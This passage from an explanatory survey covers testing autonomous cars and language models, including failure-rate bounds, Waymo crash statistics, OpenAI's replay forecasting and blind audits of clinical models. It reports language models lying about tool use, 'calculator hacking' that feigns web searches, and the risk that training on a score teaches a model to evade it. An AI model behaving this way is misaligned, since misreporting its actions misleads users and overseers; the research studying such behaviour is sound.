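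None of these systems was a neural network, and the method is hard to apply to one that receives camera images because it needs a short list of possible inputs. For the transmission, Waga allowed only full or zero throttle and full or zero brake, which gives four combinations, so the search could not find failures that require a half-pressed pedal. The standard method also assumes that the same inputs always produce the same outputs. *Probabilistic Black-Box Checking via Active MDP Learning* (Shijubo, Waga and Suenaga, 2023) removes this assumption by learning a state machine with probabilities attached to its transitions. Its method computes a strategy for choosing inputs that makes a given event, such as a communication error, as likely as possible. It then runs this strategy many times on the real system and uses a statistical test to check the predicted probability.

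### Which failures count

A requirement such as "always keep two metres" applies to every run, so a single run that breaks it is enough to show that it doesn't always hold. This is true however the tester found it, and anyone with the same simulator can usually repeat the run. The run may not reveal a fault in the driving software, though, because some situations are impossible to handle.

In the braking example, the front car's hardest stop left a gap of 1.4 metres. If the tested car's brakes can slow it at 8 metres per second squared, the software braked too gently, because the car could have stopped in 45 metres after its one-second delay and kept a gap of about 16 metres. If the brakes can manage only 5, no braking command after that delay could have kept the required distance. The failure would then be due to the slow reaction or to the tester placing the cars so close together.

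Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, build a framework for judging test methods around this problem. They ask whether a method is effective (it finds defects quickly, comprehensively and with few resources) and whether it is valid (its verdicts are right). A false rejection occurs when a car fails a test that it could not have passed under the conditions it was designed for, which include the limits of its brakes and the assumption that other drivers obey traffic rules. A false acceptance occurs when a car passes without showing any skill.

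False rejections turn out to be very common. Li and colleagues collected earlier analyses of accidents that various methods had produced in simulation:

| Test method | Accidents | Not the tested car's fault |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting positions, other cars at constant speed | 1,109 | 1,109 |
| AV-Fuzzer | 192 | 151 |
| CARLA Leaderboard | 104 | 25 |
| DriveFuzz | 31 | 10 |

Some methods also count the same failure repeatedly. Of 52 accidents that the tool DoppelTest produced, only four were distinct. The others differed only in details irrelevant to the tested car's driving, so many crashes may come from very few defects.

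A merge test can produce a false acceptance. Suppose two cars approach a merge point at the same constant speed, and they collide if both are within five metres of it at the same time. They can collide only if their distances from the merge point differ by ten metres or less. If the difference is larger, a car that ignores the other one will pass the test. Li and colleagues therefore want tests that the car can pass only by changing its speed. To avoid false rejections as well, they use the car's own acceleration and braking to calculate the hardest version of each situation that it could still handle.

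They conclude that most existing methods fail to balance these two demands. Their own tests balance them for crossings, merges and lane changes that involve one conflict with another car. Extending the calculation to a busy junction with several vehicles and pedestrians would be much harder.

A search that finds no failure is weaker evidence than even a disputed crash. A tester who used only Breach on the transmission would have found no violation of three of the third-gear requirements, and ten repetitions would have made this result look reliable, but it mainly reflected the search algorithm. An unsuccessful search is more informative if the same tool, with the same budget, has found comparable faults in similar systems, but it still covers only the inputs the tool could produce. The number of failures found can't be used as a failure rate, because the search deliberately picks situations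 that are rare on the road.

### What coverage can mean

Testers want to know how much of a system they have tested so they can interpret a search that finds no failures. Code coverage is nearly useless for a neural network. One substitute is neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that at least one test has switched on. Measuring it requires access to activations, and a high score is easy to reach. A few inputs may switch on every unit while trying very few of the possible combinations of on and off units. Even testing every combination would not show that the network responds correctly to all inputs, because different inputs can produce the same combination.

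The other option is to measure coverage of situations. Li and colleagues separate the fixed part of a situation, such as the road layout, from the moving part, such as the speeds and positions of other cars. Random routes can easily miss unusual layouts. For example, the ten built-in maps of CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator, have only two roundabouts in total. A tester can list the layouts and test each one, but speeds and positions vary continuously, so any coverage figure for them assumes that passing one test is evidence about similar situations.

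Li and colleagues tested two such assumptions on eight openly available autopilots, programs that drive a car. Four were modular, with separate components for tasks such as planning, and four were end-to-end AI systems. The first assumption, which they call rationality, is that an autopilot that passes a hard test will also pass easier versions of it. This was false for five of the eight, including all four AI systems. One of these, LMDrive, merged ahead of a car that was 35 metres from the merge point. When the testers added a second car behind the first, 45 metres from the merge point, LMDrive waited for both to pass, although the extra car should have made no difference.

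The other assumption, which they call determinacy, is that if a car completes a manoeuvre safely, it should also succeed when it starts from any point along the way. All eight autopilots broke this rule when accelerating, and seven did when braking. For example, the autopilot Apollo needed 26 metres more to stop when it began braking at 27.5 metres per second than it needed from that same speed when it had begun braking at 30. CARLA's own autopilot crossed a junction safely from one starting point but hit another car when the testers restarted it partway through the same manoeuvre.

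A likely explanation is that speed and position do not fully describe an autopilot's state. The software may also keep a plan or a record of recent commands, which the restart did not reproduce. This is a practical form of Moore's problem, in which two runs can look the same from outside while the system is in different internal states.

Li and colleagues conclude that strong safety guarantees are currently impossible and that engineers should design autopilots to be rational and determinate, though they admit it is hard to see how to ensure rationality in an end-to-end AI system. Their conclusion is convincing for guarantees that cover every case, especially as they cite a target of about one failure per hundred million hours. Sifakis argues separately that AI components alone cannot currently guarantee that level. But in the types of situation where the AI autopilots failed easier versions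 of tests they had passed, they did so in only 1.7% to 7.3% of cases. When exceptions are that rare, test coverage can still support a claim about most nearby situations, provided the tester measures how rare they are.

### Errors in the simulator

A simulator can produce failures that would never happen on a road. In the AutoMT experiment, the image editor sometimes removed trees when it added pedestrians, and the generated video could look blurred and unnaturally smooth. A network that steers differently in such a clip may be reacting to the blur. An oversimplified model of tyres or brakes could also cause crashes that a real car would avoid.

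A simulator can also hide failures by not offering the conditions that cause them. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (2024) used image generators to create driving conditions that the simulator lacked. Four driving models failed in some of these conditions, including kinds of scene where the simulator's own tests had shown no failures. Odd-looking images could have caused some of the new failures. However, the generated scenes did contain something useful for driving, because further training that included them reduced the models' misbehaviour in the simulator's own conditions by 35.2% on average, and by up to 81.7% in fog.

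A false alarm in simulation is easier to correct than a missed failure. A tester who doubts a simulated crash can recreate that situation on a closed track, with dummies in place of pedestrians. If the car passes, the result suggests that the simulator is inaccurate in that situation. A missed failure gives no indication of where to look, and repeating thousands of successful runs on a track would cancel most of the savings from simulation. More computing time doesn't help if the simulator cannot represent the condition that causes the failure.

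### Experiments in the style of psychology

An older proposal is to study driving networks the way experimental psychologists study animals and people. Psychologists could not observe memory directly, so they varied the length, grouping and timing of lists, recorded what people recalled, and built models that predicted performance on new lists. A tester could hide more and more of a stop sign, record when the car no longer brakes for it, and then vary distance and lighting one at a time. The tester would then build a model of what the network can and cannot do, and check it against situations not used to build it.

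A list of failures would record that the LMDrive car waits when a second vehicle is 45 metres from the merge point, but not why. The autopilot may become cautious whenever it detects two approaching vehicles, or it may misjudge the position of the first car when a second is close behind. To test these explanations, a tester could move the second car back to 60, 100 and 200 metres. If the autopilot kept waiting at every distance at which it could still detect the second car, that would support the first explanation. If it merged again once the two cars were well separated, that would support the second. The tester could then use a parked vehicle beside the road to check whether the extra car has to be moving.

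Either explanation would predict behaviour at untested junctions and suggest what kind of training might fix the problem. A search algorithm could find hundreds more cases of needless waiting without distinguishing between the two explanations. Such experiments are also easier on a network than on an animal, since the tester can restore the network's starting state, run copies in parallel and repeat a trial without tiring the subject.

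Generalising from the results is harder. People's memories are similar enough that a finding about one group applies reasonably well to another, but the next version of a driving network may have learned a different rule. The tester would need to repeat at least the most informative experiments after each update.

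## Estimating failure rates from road miles and replayed conversations

To estimate how often a system fails in ordinary use, a tester has to sample situations in roughly the proportions in which they occur, rather than search for failures. Operators of driverless cars do this by recording crashes over millions of miles. OpenAI has done it for language models by replaying past conversations through a model it was about to release.

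### What a run without failures proves

Suppose every trial has the same unknown probability p of failing, and the trials are independent. The probability of n trials in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. A tester who has seen such a run can reject any value of p that would have given it less than a 5% chance. The largest value that remains satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

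p ≈ 3/n.

After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. That is about 1% after 300 trials and about one in a million after 3 million. The true rate may be far lower, or zero. It may also be higher, because a system that fails at a rate of 3/n has a one in twenty chance of getting through n trials without a failure.

In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this calculation to self-driving cars. In 2013, road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. For 3/n to be that low, the cars must drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to drive that far. If one death occurred, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

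Even a perfect run of 275 million miles would only support the claim that the cars are no worse than human drivers. More precise claims need many more miles:

| What the test should establish | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
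| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than the human rate, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The second row follows from the random variation in counts. The typical error in a count of x failures is about √x, so a tester needs about 96 failures to know the rate to within 20% with 95% confidence. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, we would expect 96 deaths in 8.8 billion miles. The third row allows for a 20% chance that the test misses a real improvement. If the cars were only 5% safer than human drivers, showing the improvement in the death rate would take 215 billion miles.

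### When the calculation applies

The 3/n bound assumes independent trials, an assumption that a fleet of identical cars can easily violate. If the software mishandles flooded roads, a single storm could cause dozens of crashes. A fleet that has driven 275 million mostly dry miles has had very few independent trials on flooded roads.

The conditions also have to stay the same, since miles driven in Phoenix provide little evidence about driving in snow. The benchmark death rate for human drivers changes too. Kalra and Paddock note that it fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because of better vehicle design.

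The last assumption, that the software doesn't change, is the hardest to meet for a learned system, because strictly speaking the count restarts from zero with every new set of weights. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Derek Jones (2025) quotes the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, who defends the RAND argument provided neither the system nor its use changes. Strigini adds that the long wait is unavoidable only if accident-free driving is the sole evidence of safety.

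### What the largest American fleet has shown

When Kalra and Paddock wrote their report, Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode and had been in 11 crashes. That project became Waymo, which now runs the largest driverless taxi fleet in the United States. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo publishes these comparisons, in crashed vehicles per million miles:

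| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The benchmark comes from police reports of crashes in the same counties. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, but doesn't correct the other two outcomes for underreporting. It counts its own crashes regardless of fault. The benchmark counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. A police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average, so using crashes per mile would make human drivers look almost twice as safe.

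The reduction in injuries is far too large to be due to chance. The reduction in serious injuries is also convincing, although they are much rarer. The published figures imply about three serious-injury crashes, compared with the 58 expected from the benchmark. A count of three is compatible with a long-run average of up to about nine, which would still be a reduction of about 85%, provided the benchmark is accurate.

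The data do not yet support the same conclusion about deaths. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, 271.3 million miles would produce about three deaths, so even a count of zero would fall just short of the 95% standard. Waymo considers its mileage too low for a meaningful comparison of fatal crashes and includes them only in the broader categories.

These rates come from surface streets in five urban areas with little snow. Outside analysts have also pointed out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The cars can contact a remote employee for information in unusual situations, so the rates describe the whole service rather than the driving software alone. The rates also vary by type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% below the benchmark, but front-to-rear crashes, which include those where another driver hits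 a Waymo from behind, were only 48% below it.

Waymo also pools the miles from all its software releases, because dividing them up would leave too few for each. The comparison shows that the service has been safer than human driving on average, but not how safe the latest release is. According to Quartz, the total was just over 220 million miles in March, so the fleet covered about 50 million in the next three months. At that pace, driving 275 million miles with one version would take about 16 months. Waymo relies on separate tests to decide whether a new version is ready.

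### Replaying conversations before release

Crash records become available only after the cars are on the road. Language model developers want to know failure rates before release, but ordinary safety tests are not designed to measure them, because testers often choose prompts that are likely to cause trouble. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 produced hateful content in response to 15.9% of one set of difficult prompts, but in 0.038% of its replies to real users.

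Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe an alternative that they developed at OpenAI:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and discard the rest. The part that remains is the prefix.
2. Have the candidate model write the next reply.
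3. Have another language model grade each reply for known kinds of misbehaviour. The share of replies with a given misbehaviour is the forecast for that category.
4. After the release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The prefix supplies a realistic context and question, which also gives the model few signs that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They excluded business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not agreed to this use of their data.

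They tracked 20 categories, eleven of harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and nine of misaligned behaviour, such as inventing a tool's results. One of the nine, "calculator hacking", was new in GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for information.

The same graders produce both the forecast and the final rate. If they miss half of all lies, both numbers will be too low, but the forecast could still look accurate. The comparison tests only whether the replay reproduces real use, so developers have to check the graders separately.

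### How accurate the forecasts were

A developer may first want to know whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared their replay forecasts with forecasts from OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. These prompts cover nine of the harmful-content categories. In 13 cases, the real rate in one of these categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The replay correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of them (92%), and the Challenging Prompts did so in seven (54%).

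Three of the Challenging Prompts' six misses were in the extremism category, where no model gave an unsafe reply to them, so they could not show a change in either direction. The replay's advantage shrinks when small changes are included, with the replay getting the direction right in 20 of 27 cases and the Challenging Prompts in 16. Across all 20 categories, the replay got the direction right for 84% of the larger changes.

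The replay also predicts the rates themselves. Across 60 forecasts, covering 20 categories in each of three releases, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some categories are a hundred times as common as others, so any forecast that ranks them correctly will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the replay and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

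Williams and colleagues had anticipated this problem. They preregistered, or published in advance, their scoring method and the hypothesis that their forecasts for GPT-5.4 would beat the assumption that nothing changes. They updated the forecasts after the release but froze them before looking at the real rates. The score for each category depended on the probability that the forecast had assigned to the number of cases that actually occurred.

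The hypothesis failed. The replay did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). A few categories show how uneven the forecasts were, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's actual rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
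| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was remarkably good, given that the rate had tripled. For calculator hacking, the replay predicted a steep fall, but that rate also tripled, so the forecast was 21 times too low. Williams and colleagues concede that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

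The overall result depended heavily on the fabricated-facts category. Without it, the replay would have had the better average score, but dropping a category after seeing the results would defeat the purpose of preregistration. In the same category, a copying error put GPT-5.2's rate in the registered baseline at 74 instead of 267.7, which made the replay look better by comparison. Even with that error, the replay's advantage was not statistically significant.

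Repeating the old rates is a strong baseline because most rates change little between releases, but it can never predict a change, which is what a developer most needs to know about. The replay estimate was more accurate than the old rate in eight of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. Replay is therefore more useful for warning of large shifts than for precisely estimating stable rates.

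Williams and colleagues also searched about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed, and found none. If the search would have detected even a single case, the 3/n bound would limit the rate of any such behaviour to about 1 in 230,000. They assumed more cautiously that the search would detect a behaviour only if it occurred at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten different new behaviours, which gave a limit of about 1 in 35,000. The only evidence that the search is even this sensitive is that it detected calculator hacking when they applied it to a simulated release of GPT-5.1.

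### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the replay differs technically from the real service, or because people use the new model differently from the old one. After the release, Williams and colleagues could separate the two by having GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own deployment as well as from GPT-5.2's. This gave them three rates for each category:

- A: GPT-5.4 replaying prefixes from GPT-5.2's conversations, which was the original forecast.
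- B: GPT-5.4 replaying prefixes from its own real conversations.
- C: GPT-5.4's actual rate in use.

A and B share the model and the technical set-up, so any difference between them comes from the prefixes. B and C share the model and the source of the conversations, so any difference comes from the environment. If A were 10, B 12 and C 30, the prefixes would account for a factor of 1.2 and the environment for a factor of 2.5, which multiply to a total error of a factor of 3. One factor can also be above 1 and the other below 1, in which case they partly cancel out.

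The largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect replica of the real service, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. For calculator hacking, the environment must therefore account for at least a factor of eight. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that their tests generated replies with different software from the real service, and they have since fixed this.

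The way people use a model also changes while it is in service. For the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although OpenAI's adjustments to the models' instructions may explain part of this. Recent conversations may therefore give a better forecast than a sample spread over many months.

Agents that use tools are harder to replay. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that depend on the state of files and servers at the time. Rebuilding all of this is often impossible, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' work with its coding agent Codex.

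To check the realism, they gave a third model pairs of records, one real and one simulated, and had it pick the real one. It mistook the simulated record for the real one only 11.6% of the time when the imitation was basic. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the imitating model also had the original record, a copy of the code, examples of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services. The candidate model might still detect a difference that the third model missed.

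Researchers outside the company can't use its private conversations, but they can replay public ones. Williams and colleagues tried this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data. In 64% of cases, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more, which is only slightly better than chance.

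### Extrapolating to rarer behaviours

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures from near misses. Since a language model's output is partly random, a query that it almost always refuses may still have a small chance of producing a harmful answer. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability.

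In a larger set of queries, the highest elicitation probability will usually be higher as well. The method assumes that it rises in a regular way. Suppose a tester measures the first two rows of this table and forecasts the others:

| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability | How the tester knows |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10^−8 | measured |
| 1,000 | 10^−4 | measured |
| 10,000 | 10^−2 | forecast |
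| 100,000 | 10^−1 | forecast |

The exponent in the worst query's probability of producing a harmful answer halves each time the number of queries grows tenfold. A tester who drew one answer to each of the first 1,000 queries would almost certainly see no harmful answers. But the trend suggests that among 100,000 queries, the worst one will produce a harmful answer one time in ten.

Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which turns this pattern into a straight line. They fit a line to the ten highest-scoring test queries, relating the score to the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed it, and then extend the line to rarer queries. They justify this with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper end of a distribution approaches one of three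 shapes, and one of these, the Gumbel, produces the straight line.

To test the method, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, then measured the probability that several Claude models would respond with a specific piece of harmful information. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of set sizes, the share was 72%. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), so some forecasts must have been very far off. Fitting a bell curve to all the scores gave an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the researchers' method.

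Most of the experiment's measurements used the model's probabilities for each word, which a tester with only black-box access may not have. Such a tester can estimate them by running each query hundreds of times, which takes much more computation. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates each query's risk more efficiently and uses the results for similar forecasts. Jones and colleagues drew their test and deployment queries from the same source, and never extrapolated by more than a factor of a thousand. Real users may number in the millions, and some of them will change their queries after seeing what works.

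Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the same forecast on real user prompts labelled toxic in WildChat. They measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

A rare but dangerous kind of input can cause such an error. In another of their experiments, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test set of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the test set contains none, the line fits only the ordinary prompts, and the worst case lies far above it. The combination lock is the extreme case because it has no near misses to extrapolate from.

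Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until its worst cases follow the line. In the experiment with the optimised attacks, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. They also warn that training on a risk score can make the score a worse measure of safety, for instance if the model learns to misbehave later in its reply, where the score doesn't register it. They checked for this in a similar experiment and did not find it.

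In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) avoid extrapolation by approaching the rare event in stages. A tester might generate random prompts, keep the 10% that produce the longest replies, and make small changes to these, discarding any change that shortens the reply too much. The tester then keeps the top 10% again. After four rounds, the remaining prompts represent an event with a probability of about one in 10,000. Eshra and colleagues needed as few as 200 queries to estimate how often models produce extremely long replies. The prompts are strings of word pieces generated from random numbers, so the probabilities can be used to compare models but not to predict how often users will see the behaviour.

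### Forecasting a rate and explaining it

Williams and colleagues predicted the rate of lying about tools almost exactly without knowing why GPT-5.4 did it three times as often as GPT-5.2. Replaying conversations requires no theory of the model, because the model itself produces the replies. This makes the method useful for systems that nobody understands, but it also means that an accurate forecast gives little guidance once conditions change. The split between environment and prefixes explains why a forecast was wrong, but not why the model misbehaves. Similarly, Waymo's figures show that its cars have far fewer crashes at intersections than human drivers, but not how much of this is due to quicker reactions and how much to lower speeds.

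Calculator hacking could have at least two causes. Training may have rewarded the model for opening the browser whether or not it needed to search, or the model may have had no better way to do exact arithmetic. Either could produce a rate of 35.2 per 100,000. A proper calculator from OpenAI should largely eliminate the behaviour if the model lacked a suitable tool, but not if it had learned to open the browser because training rewarded it. A developer could test this with a counterfactual edit to the context, replaying the same prefixes with and without the calculator.

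## Blind audits of clinical prediction models with planted flaws

Researchers can judge an explanation of a system's behaviour only if they know the right answer, which they seldom do for a learned system. In a planted-flaw audit, they put a known fault into a system and ask auditors who don't know what it is to find it. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026) reports an audit of this kind on 32 models that predict how stroke patients will fare. The auditor was OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra, which could query the models but not look inside them.

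### The stroke models and their flaws

The patients came from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 people in 36 countries between 1991 and 1996. Each model receives 25 facts from the day a patient joined the trial, such as age, blood pressure and whether the patient was drowsy. Some models predict death within six months, and others predict death or dependency at six months. Liu and Yang trained the models on the 11,749 patients who joined by March 1995 and kept the 7,686 later patients for testing.

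They trained four kinds of model for each outcome:

- A logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. This one also had smooth curves for age, blood pressure and hours since the stroke.
- An explainable boosting machine learns a separate curve for each input and adds them up, with corrections for up to ten pairs of inputs.
- Gradient-boosted trees add up the results of many small decision trees.
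- The neural networks had one or two hidden layers of 8 to 32 units.

All eight models were about equally accurate. Given one patient who had the outcome and one who didn't, each assigned the higher risk to the right patient about 79% of the time.

The models express risk as log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the outcome. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a 50% risk and log-odds of 1 to 73%. If f(x) is the clean model's output for patient x, the flawed copy returns

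f′(x) = f(x) + δ(x),

where δ is the planted flaw.

For example, take a drowsy 72-year-old woman with a total anterior circulation syndrome, a severe form of stroke. Suppose a clean model gives her log-odds of 1.5, an 82% risk of death or dependency, and would give 0.6 if she were alert. Three of the flaws that Liu and Yang planted would change her prediction as follows:

| Kind of flaw | Planted example | δ for this patient | New log-odds | New risk |
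|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-predicted subgroup | −1 for women with this syndrome | −1 | 0.5 | 62% |
| Reversed risk factor | Drowsiness lowers the risk | −2 × (1.5 − 0.6) = −1.8 | −0.3 | 43% |
| Implausible step | +1 above the age of 69 | +1 | 2.5 | 92% |

In the clean model, drowsiness raises her log-odds by 0.9. The reversal subtracts twice that amount, so drowsiness now lowers them by 0.9.

Liu and Yang made three flawed copies of each of the eight clean models, one with each kind of flaw, and mixed the 24 copies with the originals. A program chose the subgroups, risk factors and cut points at random, within limits that kept the flaws fairly large.

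### Blinding and scoring rules

GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times, in separate sessions. Its only tool ran Python code that it wrote, which could call a function that returned the audited model's log-odds for any hypothetical patients. The prompt asked for problems of the three relevant kinds but did not mention planted flaws. It was identical for the clean and flawed versions of a model, so it did not reveal which version was being audited.

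Before the first session, Liu and Yang noticed that the tool's error messages could break the blinding by revealing the layer of code that added the flaw. They fixed this, and afterwards searched the record of every tool call for attempts to look inside the tool or the model. They found none in the query-only sessions.

They also fixed the scoring rules before any session, and a program applied them. A reported subgroup counted as correct if the patients it shared with the planted subgroup made up at least half of the patients in the two combined, and if the reported shift was −0.5 or lower. A reported step had to name the right input and direction, and its cut point had to be within 10% of that input's range from the planted one. They kept the plan in a private repository rather than a public registry, so readers have to trust their record of the timing.

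### Describing a model from queries

Each audit had to include a surrogate model, a simpler formula that imitates the audited model's outputs. An auditor can build one from queries alone:

1. Invent a typical patient and record the model's log-odds.
2. Change one input at a time to measure its effect. If the log-odds start to rise with age only after 70, the formula needs a term such as 0.04 × max(age − 70, 0).
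3. Change two inputs together and compare the result with the sum of their separate effects. If being female adds 0.1 and the severe syndrome adds 1.2, but the two together add only 0.3, the formula needs an extra term of −1.0 for patients with both.
4. Query many varied patients and adjust all the coefficients to fit the answers as closely as possible.

The third step would expose the planted subgroup in the table.

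Language models have only recently become good at this kind of work. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o randomly chosen inputs to hidden functions, along with the outputs. Its descriptions of the functions stopped improving after about ten examples. It did better when it chose its own queries. Another session of the same model, given those queries and their answers, did worse than the session that chose them, so part of the benefit came from the model testing its own guesses.

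Liu and Yang measured the faithfulness of each surrogate g by

R² = 1 − Σ(g(x) − f′(x))² / Σ(f′(x) − m)²,

where m is the audited model's average log-odds and the sums run over the later patients. Suppose the audited model gives four patients log-odds of −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the surrogate gives −0.8, 0.1, 0.9 and 1.8. The squared errors add up to 0.1 and the squared distances from the average to 5, so R² is 0.98. A value of 1 means perfect agreement with the model. Whether the patients lived or died does not enter the calculation.

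GPT-6 Astra's surrogates had a mean R² of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for a conventional surrogate that Liu and Yang fitted as a human analyst might. GPT-6 Astra's formulas were also much longer, with a median of 128 terms against 42. They were least accurate for the neural networks, where they missed the log-odds by 0.27 on average, enough to turn a 50% risk into 57%.

A high R² does not guarantee that a surrogate reproduces every important flaw. If the log-odds have a variance of 1.5 across patients, a surrogate that is perfect except for missing a shift of −1 in 6% of them still has an R² of about 0.96. The search for flaws therefore needs a score separate from R².

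### Planted flaws found

GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 sessions. The three sessions on each model always agreed, so the 72 sessions amount to 24 independent results, of which 23 were successes (95% interval 80% to 99%). It missed only the smallest reversal, in a logistic regression where a visuospatial disorder had originally raised the log-odds of death by 0.29. In 68 of the 69 successful sessions, it listed the planted flaw first.

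A short program with no language model found all 24. Liu and Yang wrote it knowing the three kinds of flaw, and gave it a list of established risk factors, so it only had to check whether any of them had the wrong sign in the prediction model. They had also improved it before the audits, after it found none of the planted subgroups in a trial on simulated outcomes. The language model devised its own search and supplied its own medical knowledge, but its prompt also named the three kinds of flaw. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well either would detect a kind of flaw not named in advance.

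### False alarms

The language model reported 1,132 problems across its sessions, far more than the planted flaws. A program could check 1,089 of them with further queries. A reported step passed only if the clinical model's average prediction jumped by at least 0.25 at the cut point. Of the checked reports, 655 (60%) failed, while Liu and Yang had expected at most 10% to fail.

They then classified the failures by rules they wrote after seeing the results:

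| Result of the check | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 434 | 40% |
| Present, but smaller than the threshold | 412 | 38% |
| True only for some patients | 79 | 7% |
| Not found in the model | 164 | 15% |

Nearly all the reports in the second row were of steps in tree models or explainable boosting machines, whose learned curves consist of small steps. The steps had a median size of 0.15, which would change a 50% risk to 54%. The steps were real, but few of them would matter to a doctor. This row has no minimum size, and one in eight of the steps was below 0.05.

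The clean models are a harder test, because the buyer of a real model doesn't know whether it has a serious flaw. GPT-6 Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 sessions on clean models, and averaged 17.3 problems per session, compared with 10.0 on flawed models. The order of the list was little help, since the first problem passed the check in only six sessions and wasn't in the model at all in 11. A reported problem is therefore weak evidence that a model needs fixing until someone has measured the problem's size. This is easy to do, because the check needs only more queries and no patient records, so Liu and Yang suggest having a program check each report before a person reads it.

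### Queries compared with weights

Liu and Yang repeated the audits of the two clean neural networks with the weights loaded into the tool. The mean R² was 0.951 with the weights and 0.947 without them. The comparison is very small, and it cannot show whether weights help to find a planted flaw because neither network had one.

Liu and Yang's earlier experiment, reported in *Computation, not weight access* (2026), tested this more thoroughly. They trained networks with up to 38,401 weights on simulated patients with bleeding around the brain, and planted a relationship in some of the data, such as a risk that rises only when two laboratory values are both high. Given a calculation tool, GPT-6 Astra recovered the relationship in all 39 sessions that had one and reported no such relationship in the other 21. Twelve of the 39 successes came from queries alone.

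The researchers also lowered the recorded death rate of women farmers over 65 in one network's training data, as if many deaths at home had gone unrecorded. The auditor identified this group in all three sessions with access to the weights and all three without. Unlike the flaws in the stroke models, this one was learned in training.

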